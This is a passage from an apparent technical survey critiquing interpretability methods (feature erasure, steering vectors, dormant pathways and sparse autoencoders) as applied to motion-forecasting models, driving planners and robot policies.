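If B's forecast speeds up by as much as expected from the difference between the cars, the information along $v$ is sufficient to produce the change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, contrasts this with erasure, which removes a feature to see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Erasure comes closest to testing whether a model depends on a feature.

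Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied erasure to the language model BERT. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), removes the directions used by one linear probe after another, much as Joseph and colleagues did to count the dimensions of heading. A probe could tell with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59 per cent for always guessing the most common class. Erasing this information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which rose slightly from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasure hurt word prediction.

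Any large change to a hidden state can hurt predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that INLP often fails this control. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after each kind of removal, compared with 94.1 per cent of the time without any removal.

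| Erased property | INLP | As many random directions | Mean projection | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% | 93.7–94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% | 93.9–94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 94.0–94.1% |

INLP needed between 240 and 779 projections. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions can leave almost nothing, and comparing INLP with random removal gives little evidence about grammar. Mean projection, which removes one difference of means per class, and LEACE needed only 12 to 45 projections. Both did far more damage than random removal, which is evidence that BERT uses these grammatical properties.

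*LEACE* (2023) introduced the last of these methods, which makes the smallest change to the hidden states that leaves them uncorrelated with a feature. For a single number such as speed, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - a\,w^\top(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state, $w$ the weights of a linear regression for speed and $a$ the matching pattern. The filter estimates how far a car's speed is from the average, and the method subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the two-coordinate example used earlier for filters and patterns, removing the filter alone left a second probe with 60 per cent accuracy. After LEACE, no linear probe can do better than guessing. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply removing a steering vector is equivalent to LEACE if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

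*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover a feature after linear erasure, and a forecasting model's decoder is a nonlinear predictor. In the earlier example, the hidden state stores velocity as two components, and neither is correlated with speed. LEACE would leave that hidden state unchanged, and the decoder could still compute the speed. An unchanged forecast therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores speed.

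Erasing speed also removes part of anything correlated with it, including agent type, so a worse forecast may not be due to the loss of speed. Elazar and colleagues address this by giving the model back the true value of the erased property and retraining the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage. In the repeat experiment, word accuracy after erasing grammatical relations recovered to about 97 per cent with mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87 per cent with INLP.

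### Steering RedMotion

Taş and Wagner's only test of whether the model uses the direction was to add their control vectors $V$, multiplied by a strength $\tau$, to the hidden states at every time step. This lengthens a 50-millisecond forecast by about 1 millisecond.

They then varied $\tau$ and measured the relative change in predicted speed. On Waymo, they limited the analysis to changes within ±50 per cent, which is roughly one standard deviation around the mean speed of each agent type. The table gives the Pearson correlation between $\tau$ and the change in speed, and the reported R².

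| Speed vector | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, plain PCA, low to high | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| Waymo, SAE, low to high | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| Waymo, SAE, low to moderate | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Waymo, SAE, moderate to high | 0.355 | −0.734 |
| Waymo, SAE, low to high, first module | 0.959 | 0.654 |
| Waymo, Koopman autoencoder, low to high | 0.991 | −0.057 |
| Argoverse 2, plain PCA, low to moderate | 0.877 | 0.275 |

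The Koopman autoencoder is an alternative to the SAE that models how hidden states change from one time step to the next. Its correlation of 0.991 seems inconsistent with its reported R², because a line fitted to data with that correlation has an R² of 0.98. The reported R² probably compares the percentage change in speed with $\tau$ itself. A vector then scores well only if $\tau = -50$ reduces speed by about 50 per cent, but the Koopman vector needs values of $\tau$ about a hundred times smaller. R² therefore depends partly on how a vector is scaled, and dividing the Koopman vector by 100 would raise its R² to about 0.98 without changing the forecasts it can produce.

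On Argoverse 2, the reported R² is 0.275, but a fitted line would have an R² of 0.77. A more serious defect is that the vector cannot reduce predicted speed by more than 3 per cent. It comes from the model with Waymo's track lengths, whose speed probe was also less accurate than the one on Waymo. Taş and Wagner conclude that precise steering requires separable features, but two models are little evidence for this, especially as most of the gap in accuracy probably comes from the "backwards" class, which was not used to fit either vector.

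The failure between moderate and high speed is harder to explain if speed has a single latent direction. If the hidden states of cars moved along a straight line as speed increased, and the decoder read speed from that line, a vector between any two speed classes would steer equally well. PCA may have missed the line because the two class means are so close. Alternatively, speed may follow a curve, or the vectors starting from low speed may work partly through agent type rather than speed alone.

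The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. For a small push, the predicted speed $f$ changes by approximately

$$f(h+\tau V) - f(h) \approx \tau\,\nabla f(h)^\top V.$$

This is proportional to $\tau$ for any vector that affects predicted speed. The formula doesn't guarantee a nearly straight line over the whole range of ±50 per cent, but such a line still doesn't show that the vector represents speed.

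One of the example scenes is more informative. A car was about to turn right, and when Taş and Wagner used the vector to raise its speed, the forecast switched to a different route that also followed the lanes. Stretching the original path could not have produced this route, so the decoder must have combined the altered hidden states with the map, as a model that uses speed should. Counting such route changes over many scenes, and comparing them with those caused by past tracks that really were faster, would make this evidence much stronger.

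### The artificially slowed Waymo test

Taş and Wagner also used the speed vector to adapt RedMotion to slower traffic. They took the first half of each road user's future path in the Waymo validation data and spread it over the full forecast period, which halves the future speed but leaves the past tracks unchanged. They then ran a model trained on normal Waymo data, with and without the refined vector.

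| Strength $\tau$ | Average error | Error at the end | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 3.271 m | 4.617 m | 58.0% |
| −30 | 1.685 m | 2.870 m | 22.4% |
| −50 | 1.174 m | 1.798 m | 23.6% |
| −70 | 1.808 m | 2.035 m | 30.2% |

The errors are distances between the true path and the closest of the six predicted paths. At $\tau = -50$, the average error falls by 64 per cent. The share of forecasts that overlap with another road user also falls, from 22.0 to 17.4 per cent.

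A much simpler method should do at least as well. One can leave the model alone, take the first half of each predicted path and spread it over 8 seconds. If $p(t)$ is the normal forecast and $y(t)$ the original future path, the slowed path is $y(t/2)$ and the shortened forecast is $p(t/2)$. Apart from small interpolation errors, the average error is then

$$\frac{1}{8}\int_0^8 \lVert p(t/2)-y(t/2)\rVert\,dt = \frac{1}{4}\int_0^4 \lVert p(u)-y(u)\rVert\,du.$$

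This is the model's ordinary error over the first four seconds, when forecasts are most accurate. Shortening requires no more knowledge than using the vector does, because Taş and Wagner chose $\tau = -50$ knowing that they had halved the speeds. They did not test shortening as a baseline and compared the vector only with no vector. The vector would probably do worse than shortening. Its ability to change routes is no advantage here, because the slowed road users keep to their original paths.

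The test is also weak evidence of whether RedMotion uses speed. A car's past track still shows it moving at its original speed, so the best forecast for this test disregards that speed. Any vector that roughly halved the predicted distances would improve the score, whatever it represented.

### How large is a push of 50?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many geometrically different vectors have practically the same effect on a language model's output. The approximation for small pushes explains why. Adding anything perpendicular to the gradient $\nabla f$ to a vector leaves its effect on speed unchanged, and with 128 dimensions there are 127 independent ways to do so. Even a random vector typically changes predicted speed by about 9 per cent as much as an equally long push along the gradient, so a random push 11 times as long would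 typically have about the same effect.

The length of a push therefore matters, and the pushes in RedMotion seem to be very long. A principal component has length 1, and the R² of 0.969 for the plain PCA vector implies that $\tau$ nearly equals the percentage change in speed. Halving the predicted speed would then take a push of about 50 units. That is more than four times the average distance between class means on Waymo, which is 11.24 units, or only 3.4 if Taş and Wagner reported the squared distance.

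This comparison also raises doubts about how much of the model's response to speed the vector captures. Suppose the means for low and high speed are 22 units apart, twice the average distance. Moving a car's hidden state that far along the vector would change its predicted speed by about 22 per cent. But the two classes are at least 25 km/h apart, or about 70 per cent of the speed of a car travelling at 36 km/h. If these figures are on the same scale, RedMotion's decoder gets most of its information about speed from elsewhere. Swapping the complete hidden states of slow and fast cars would show how large an effect to expect.

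Long pushes can also create hidden states that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this problem with three common methods, including adding a difference of means. Swapping a single coordinate can cause it too. Suppose a hidden state stores velocity and every car in the data drives at 10 metres per second. Replacing a northbound car's eastward velocity with an eastbound car's changes its velocity to (10, 10), a speed of 14.1 metres per second.

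Some of these shifts are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Others activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with two classes, A and B:

- Class A has the hidden states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B has the hidden states (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).
- The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

One unit in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, which is zero for all four hidden states. Adding the difference of means to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output rises to 0.5. The network now chooses class A, but only because of this unit, which it never uses to recognise A otherwise. The added vector is exactly one difference of means, far shorter in relative terms than the vectors added in RedMotion.

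Taş and Wagner stress that their steered forecasts remain feasible. Feasibility is useful for control, but the decoder may produce realistic paths from almost any hidden state, since training rewards them. Grant and colleagues show, with an extended version of their example, that the same change to the hidden state can be harmless in one scene and cause an error in another. Testing a few steered scenes therefore can't establish that a vector is safe to use.

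### Dormant pathways

Even a short push along a direction can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a latent direction can pass a swapping test even though the model never uses it. Such a direction combines two unrelated parts. One varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output. The other can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value for all inputs.

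For speed, take a hidden state with two coordinates. The first equals the car's speed relative to some slow car, and the decoder ignores it. The second is always zero, but the decoder would add it to the predicted speed if it were not. A slow car has the hidden state (0, 0) and a car that is 10 metres per second faster has (10, 0). Swapping the fast car's value into the slow car along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

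$$(0,0) + \frac{10}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt 2} = (5, 5).$$

The predicted speed rises by 5 metres per second, so $v$ appears to carry speed. But swapping the whole hidden state gives (10, 0), which doesn't change the forecast.

Makelov and colleagues found latent directions like this in the language model GPT-2. One seemed to encode the order of two names in a sentence, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They found it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it produces the desired output.

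Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues identify illusory directions by removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the next layer and checking whether the direction still has its effect. The reply applies this check to a tiny network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which copies a number $x$ to its output. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so only the third coordinate carries the signal to the output. When the input is 1, replacing the third coordinate with its value for an input of 5 correctly changes the output to 5. After the part that doesn't affect the output is removed, the same swap gives only 1.8. The check would therefore reject the only coordinate that the network uses.

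Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. In the relevant layers, the swaps produced the intended answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time. The original paper had relied on how far the swaps shifted the model's preference between the two names.

The reply shows that the check is unreliable, and that dormant pathways may be less common than Makelov and colleagues suggest. It doesn't remove the problem in the speed example, where swapping along $v$ changes the forecast but swapping the complete hidden state does not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this comparison as a general reference. It proves that when a hidden state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole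 only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, swapping along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (5, −5), which lowers the predicted speed by 5 and cancels the rise from swapping along $v$.

Such excesses are common with DAS. For film reviews in one small language model, the trained direction moved the answer three times as far as the complete hidden state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the whole input, rather than to have the largest possible effect. This removed most of the excess, so it came largely from the training goal, not the network.

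The vectors of Taş and Wagner are less exposed to this problem because they were not trained to change forecasts. A plain PCA vector is computed from differences between real hidden states, so it is zero in any coordinate that never varies. A refined vector could be nonzero there because it includes the SAE's decoder bias. The freely chosen $\tau$ can still inflate the effect of both kinds of vector.

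Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect dormant pathways. They planted such pathways in four language models without changing any of the models' normal answers, then ran 1.4 million interventions. The distance between an altered hidden state and its nearest normal neighbour did not reveal which interventions relied on the planted pathways. On a task with gendered pronouns, the interventions that relied on them were closer to normal hidden states than the others were. DAS also selected for the planted pathways, which accounted for 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on this task.

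Checking later units in the network worked better. Liu and Chen restricted these units to the ranges they have in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This usually revealed the planted pathways, unless each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions seemed to rely on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a grammar task, but only with a version of DAS that was prevented from using the genuine latent direction. Dormant pathways may be rare for simple vectors, though nobody knows how common they are in forecasting models.

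### Why the swap has to be simple

A researcher can transform the hidden states with a nonlinear function, swap some of the resulting coordinates and transform them back, so the swap doesn't have to follow a straight latent direction. This flexibility would suit a feature like heading, but it can make the test meaningless.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if swapping values inside the network has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently powerful transformation can match any network to any algorithm. They also did this with language models with random weights. The algorithm picks out the right name in a sentence, which these models cannot do, but the swaps produced the intended answer every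 time.

Nonlinear swaps have the same problem as large probes, although they are supposed to test more than probing does. A powerful transformation can compute speed from any representation that preserves the input and then write whatever the decoder needs. Linear swaps are much more restricted, so their success is better evidence about the network. Anyone who uses a nonlinear swap for speed or heading should also train the same kind of swap on a forecasting model with random weights and report how often it succeeds.

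### What a convincing test for speed would contain

The test should start by editing the input track, which shows how a change of speed affects the model's forecasts. One can reuse the stretched tracks suggested earlier for checking latent directions, at 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and store the forecasts along with the hidden states. The change in the hidden states gives a natural size for each push, and the change in the forecasts gives the expected effect. The model's response to the edited track is the right standard for testing a vector, even though that response could itself be wrong, as the vehicle models' responses to changed commands were.

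In a dose-response test, each push should be just large enough to move the hidden state as far along the vector as stretching the track did. Predicted speed should then rise by about as much as it did for the stretched track. This must hold for individual cars, not only on average, and separately at low, moderate and high speeds. If it takes a push five times as large to produce the same rise, the vector captures only a small part of what the decoder uses.

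**Specificity.** The push should change the route, the predicted heading and the forecasts for other road users no more than the stretched track does. A probe for agent type should give the same answer as it did before the push. The acceleration and agent-type vectors need the same test because they are almost parallel to the speed vector. If they change speed just as well and with the same side effects, there is no reason to single out one of the three as the "speed" vector.

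Adding a hundred random vectors of the same length as the speed vector to the hidden states would show how much predicted speed changes under any push of that size. Uniformly random vectors are a weak control, because much of their length may fall in dimensions where hidden states hardly vary. A stricter control is to shuffle the speed labels among the road users, refit the vector each time with the same method and scale it to the same length. The speed vector should have a larger effect than nearly all of these.

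**Erasure.** One test is to use LEACE to remove speed from the hidden states at every time step, using only vehicles so that differences between agent types don't affect the result. New linear and nonlinear probes must then fail to recover speed. If the decoder uses speed, its forecasts should shift towards the average, becoming too fast for slow cars and too slow for fast ones. General damage to the hidden states would not produce this pattern, and erasing a random direction should not either. Restoring the true speed and retraining the decoder should repair the forecasts.

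A vector could pass the steering tests even if erasing it leaves the forecasts intact. The decoder would then respond to the vector but also have another source of information about speed, perhaps encoded nonlinearly. An engineer could still use the vector to make the model predict slower motion, but a safety monitor that read speed from it could miss an error in the speed the forecast depends on.

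## Sparse features for speed and braking in driving planners

Probes and control vectors start from labels, so they can only find what someone thought to label. A planner may well compute something that no dataset labels, such as a reason to brake. Taş and Wagner used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to refine vectors for classes they had already defined, but training an SAE requires no labels. Researchers can examine what each of its learned vectors, or features, responds to and name it afterwards.

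Two teams have tried this on end-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a path for the ego vehicle. In this section, speed and braking refer to the ego vehicle unless stated otherwise.

### A planner with one camera

For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small planner called SMTS. It takes one front-camera image, the ego vehicle's motion over the past four seconds, and the route intent (straight, left or right). They trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset that favours rare and difficult situations. Its average error over a five-second path is 1.40 metres, slightly lower than the 1.48 to 1.50 metres of three comparable planners.

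The design of SMTS suits this kind of analysis because, if past motion and intent stay the same, the image can affect the path only through a single vector of 384 numbers, the query. The query starts as an encoding of past motion and intent, and four attention blocks add information from the image to it. From the final query, SMTS computes 50 candidate paths as sequences of accelerations and turning rates, then scores them and picks the best.

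Gagvani and colleagues trained an SAE with 384 features on the final query. The SAE keeps the 24 largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero.

### Four clusters of features

They then grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes. They kept the 258 features active in between 0.5 and 50 per cent of the 106,360 validation scenes and linked two features if their on–off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters. The table describes the 50 scenes that activate each cluster most, with speed and braking in standard deviations from the average scene.

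| Features in cluster | Route intent | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | straight | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| 34 | straight | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| 36 | left | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| 27 | right | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The clusters don't depend much on the method. A stricter threshold of 0.40 keeps the core of all four clusters and adds two tiny ones, and a clustering method without a threshold puts 94.3 per cent of the features in the same groups. But a threshold of 0.20 puts nearly all the features in one cluster.

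Gagvani and colleagues assigned every validation scene to its most active cluster, and the cluster's intent was correct for 98.3 per cent of scenes (99.8 per cent for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right). Given these figures, between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes must be "straight", so always answering "straight" would be correct that often. Intent is also an input to the query, so the result shows that the SAE preserves a known input in an orderly form. This is a useful check on the SAE but provides little evidence of what the planner learned.

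The split between slow and fast driving is more interesting because nobody used speed to form the clusters. This split too must come largely from an input, in this case past motion, since a single image shows no movement and the type of road is only a rough guide to speed.

Gagvani and colleagues describe speed as a continuous factor that the clusters recover. Two clusters can't establish that. They also don't show that the planner treats slow and fast driving as separate states, because the SAE's coefficients cannot be negative. Suppose the query represents speed $s$ along a single latent direction $v$, measured from the average speed $\bar s$. An SAE then needs two features to rebuild it:

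$$(s-\bar s)\,v = \max(0,\,s-\bar s)\,v + \max(0,\,\bar s-s)\,(-v).$$

One feature is active only above the average speed and the other only below it. Because they are never active together, they would end up in different clusters even if the planner had a single speed axis. Comparing the decoder vectors of the slow and fast clusters would help to show whether it does, since opposite directions would suggest a single axis.

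### How much comes from the image?

To find out how much the features depend on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 validation images with all three intents and two artificial histories, one with the car stopped and one with it driving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance of the SAE coefficients among the three inputs and their interactions. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on another, as when a red light matters only if the car is moving.

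| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and intent together | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

Two thirds of the variance is therefore unrelated to the image, but because a third remains, the features cannot merely copy intent and past motion.

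The shares depend on the experiment's design. If both histories had shown a moving car, one at 5 and one at 6 metres per second, past motion would probably have accounted for much less. The interactions are also hard to interpret, because keeping only the top 24 coefficients creates some interactions itself. A change of intent can push an image feature out of the top 24 even if the query just adds the effects of the two inputs.

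### Edited camera images

The next experiment changed only the image. An object detector listed what was in each of 1,000 scenes, a vision-language model proposed a suitable edit, and an image generator carried it out. This produced 615 edited images. Of these, 193 changed a green light to red, 95 changed a red light to green, 145 added a pedestrian and 46 added a stop sign. The rest made other changes to lights, signs and pedestrians.

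In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. The image affects the plan only through the query, so the query's 384 numbers must contain the information that caused the stop.

Edited photographs are less controlled than the matched street scenes that Theodoridis and colleagues rendered. Gagvani and colleagues show an edit that added an oddly placed stop sign and also deleted parked cars. Another edit added a pedestrian on a pavement away from the planned path. Changes in SAE features after such edits may have little to do with the object named in the edit.

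### Do the features that respond to a red light cause braking?

Gagvani and colleagues took the features that responded most to a red light, a new stop sign or a new pedestrian, and compared the change in each feature's coefficient after the edit with the change in planned braking when they increased the coefficient themselves. If a feature represents the reason to stop, the two changes should have the same sign. They did in 61 per cent of cases, and the correlation between them was 0.172.

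This is weak support for a causal reading of individual features. A correlation of 0.172 means that the response to the edit accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in the effect on braking. The sign agreement may be close to chance, which can be higher than 50 per cent. If 70 per cent of these features became more active after the edits and 70 per cent increased braking, the signs would agree for 58 per cent of features even if the two properties were unrelated. A correlation of this size is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only with about 130 or more independent features, and features that are active together are not independent. The paper reports no significance test for either figure.

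The two measurements also come from different scenes. The first uses the edited images, while the second uses scenes in which the feature was already most active. This matters because a feature might cause braking at a junction but have no effect on an open road.

Yet a weak correlation is compatible with a strong joint effect. For small changes, the change in braking $\beta$ after an edit is approximately

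$$\Delta\beta \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial \beta}{\partial z_i}\,\Delta z_i,$$

plus a contribution from whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, where $z_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$. Many small terms can add up to a full stop even if 39 per cent of them have the wrong sign. A more direct test would keep the red light in the image but return one feature at a time to its value before the edit. If the car then drove on, that feature would have carried the information. If no single feature made much difference, one could return groups of them together.

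A feature's behaviour in ordinary driving predicts its effect somewhat better. Across 270 features, the correlation between a feature's association with braking in unedited scenes and its effect on braking when increased was 0.434, but the two had the same sign for only 56.7 per cent of features. For path curvature, the signs matched for 40.3 per cent, so a feature named after the curves it accompanies would usually have the opposite effect.

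Feature 137 has the clearest effect on braking. At the highest strength tested, it increased planned braking by 0.72 standard deviations on average, and braking rose in all 64 test scenes. But it belongs to the cluster for fast, straight driving, so someone who named it after its cluster might expect it to speed the car up.

One possible explanation is that SMTS takes the starting speed for each candidate path from the recorded motion. Increasing a speed feature in the query doesn't change that starting speed, but it may lead the later layers to compute accelerations suited to a faster car, which needs to brake harder. Feature 137 might equally represent a reason for a fast car to slow down. Checking whether its coefficient rises with speed on empty roads would help distinguish these explanations.

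Gagvani and colleagues also trained a small network to correct the scores of the 50 candidate paths. It reduced the average path error by 3.44 per cent with SAE features as input and by 2.74 per cent with the raw query, a difference of about one centimetre. Because the SAE receives only the query, any real gain would come from making the query's information easier to use.

### Speed and acceleration in published planners

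In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two existing planners, GTRS and iPad, on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Both planners compute many candidate paths and score each one. Motzkus and Bernhard placed the SAE just before the scoring module, where every candidate has its own hidden state.

Speed, acceleration and the driving command are inputs to these planners, and Motzkus and Bernhard use them to choose among SAEs. Their first measure, ego correlation, takes the SAE feature that correlates best with each input and averages these correlations. A high value means that single features follow the inputs closely. The second, ego probing, fits linear probes to all SAE coefficients and combines three results:

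$$S = 0.5\,F_{\text{cmd}} + 0.5\,R^2_{\text{ego}} - 0.2\,\max(0,\;a_{\text{log}} - a_{\text{random}}).$$

$F_{\text{cmd}}$ is the macro-F1 for the driving command, $R^2_{\text{ego}}$ is the joint score for speed and acceleration, and $a_{\text{log}}$ is a probe's accuracy at identifying the recorded drive a scene comes from. The last term penalises an SAE for memorising drives, but the penalty is mild. A score of 0.91 could come from command and motion probes that score 0.91 with no memorisation, or from perfect ones on an SAE whose features let a probe identify the drive 45 percentage points more often than chance.

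The table shows the SAEs for GTRS that use the same top-coefficient rule as Gagvani and colleagues. The last column is the benchmark's overall driving score when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden state. The score without an SAE is 0.524.

| SAE features (active at once) | Variance explained | Ego correlation | Ego probing | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (16) | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.485 |
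| 128 (32) | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.418 |
| 256 (64) | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 (64) | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 (128) | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.552 |

Motzkus and Bernhard preferred the SAE with 256 features. They think larger SAEs spread speed and acceleration over several features, which would explain why ego correlation falls while probing results hardly change. Ego correlation is averaged over all inputs, so it doesn't show how well any single feature tracks speed.

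### From features to driving scores

GTRS predicts a separate score for each aspect of driving, such as progress, collisions and traffic lights. This makes it possible to measure which features affect which score $f_h$. Attribution patching gives a quick estimate for all features at once,

$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar z_i),$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average over the dataset. For the most promising features, Motzkus and Bernhard then replaced $z_i$ with $\bar z_i$ and measured the actual change in the score, a method called activation patching.

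They applied this to a group of features that are active when another car is ahead. These features affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Their influence on the collision scores grew substantially, as it should, for candidate paths that would hit the car ahead.

Motzkus and Bernhard interpret the link to traffic lights as a learned correlation, since a car close ahead often means a junction or a red light. This is plausible, and a probe for "car ahead" would not have revealed the link. But their method keeps a link if it is strong relative to the strongest feature for the same score, and the traffic-light score is almost always near its maximum, so the absolute effect could be tiny. Removing the car from the image while leaving the traffic light in place would show whether the score depends on the car.

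### Suppressing three features

In the last experiment, Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it lowered several scores, and features 59 and 71 because both were closely related to 177. They report only the combined effect, so the contribution of each feature is unknown.

| Measure | With SAE | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
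| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The overall score is also better than the original planner's 0.524. The car drives more cautiously. It makes less progress, but it collides and leaves the road less often.

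This is a real change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the three features represent a mistake. The SAEs in the earlier table each explain at least 96 per cent of the variance, yet their driving scores range from 0.418 to 0.552. Small disturbances at this point in GTRS can evidently change the score by more than the 0.096 gained here. One of those SAEs beat the original planner without anyone suppressing a feature. Setting many random groups of three features to zero would show how unusual the gain is. Giving predicted progress less weight when GTRS chooses a path might produce the same caution without an SAE, and this simpler alternative is also worth testing.

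Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more targeted intervention in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*. They studied driving world models, which predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do, and used small groups of vectors in place of single SAE features. In one scene, strengthening part of a group associated with cars slowed the ego vehicle and prevented a simulated collision with a truck. In another, removing a group associated with roads did the same.

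The two scenes were selected, and the edits came from an exploratory search. The first edit was about ten times as large as the hidden states it changed, and the second was two and a half times as large, so neither shows how the model normally produces a plan to slow down.

### What SAEs find in robot policies

Research on robot arms has gone further in testing such features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026), Swann, McGranahan and colleagues trained SAEs on policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable, but a feature could qualify even if it responded to only one recorded scene.

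Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, then trained a classifier on statistics such as how many recordings activate a feature and how long it stays active. The classifier labelled 97 per cent of the features in a policy called π0.5 as memorised when the policy was trained on a small simulated dataset, and 89 per cent when it was trained on a larger, more varied real one. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only 30 labelled examples, and the researchers think they missed some general features. The difference between the datasets still suggests that planners trained on few roads could have many features for particular junctions.

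Some of the general features had effects that matched their names. For example, strengthening a feature that is active when the gripper is above an object made the robot hover there without grasping. Many others had clear names but little effect or unpredictable effects.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, instead ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at key moments in the robot's motion, such as a grasp or a release. Setting the top features to zero one at a time reduced the success rate of the policy OpenVLA from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent on average. Doing the same to features chosen for high average activity reduced it only to 63.5 per cent, and with random features it was 68.7 per cent.

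Their results also support the doubts about GTRS. In one layer of OpenVLA, an SAE explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet replacing the hidden states with its reconstructions reduced the success rate to zero. In π0.5, strengthening a randomly chosen feature made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, almost as much as the 7.2-centimetre increase from a selected feature in a different task. Without random features for comparison, either increase would have looked like evidence of a "lifting" feature.

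### Naming afterwards or probing

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) argues for SAEs on the grounds that probes alone don't provide a set of features for comparing different models. For speed, though, a probe is the better tool, because researchers can compare its error in km/h with a baseline, while an SAE may split speed across dozens of features. Gagvani and colleagues' selection rule discards features that are active in more than half of all scenes. This could exclude the best speed feature, since one that follows speed whenever the car moves might be active that often.

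An advantage of SAEs is that they could assign different features to different causes of braking, such as red lights, stop signs and cars ahead, which a probe for "will brake" merges into one class. However, the same selection rule could discard features for rare causes. It removed 81 of the 340 features that were active at all in the validation scenes because they were active too seldom. Some of these may reflect memorisation of a single drive, while others could respond to an unusual hazard.

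Names given to features after they are learned are prone to the same confounds as probes, and the confounds are harder to detect. If there is a car ahead in each of the scenes that activate a feature most, the feature could represent the car, low speed or dense traffic. The top scenes also don't show when the feature is moderately active. A name should therefore be treated as a prediction, which other people can test by using it to guess how active the feature will be in new scenes.

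Even a name that passes this test may not reflect anything the planner learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores for features do not distinguish trained language models from random ones. Neither planner study trained an SAE on an untrained copy of its planner.

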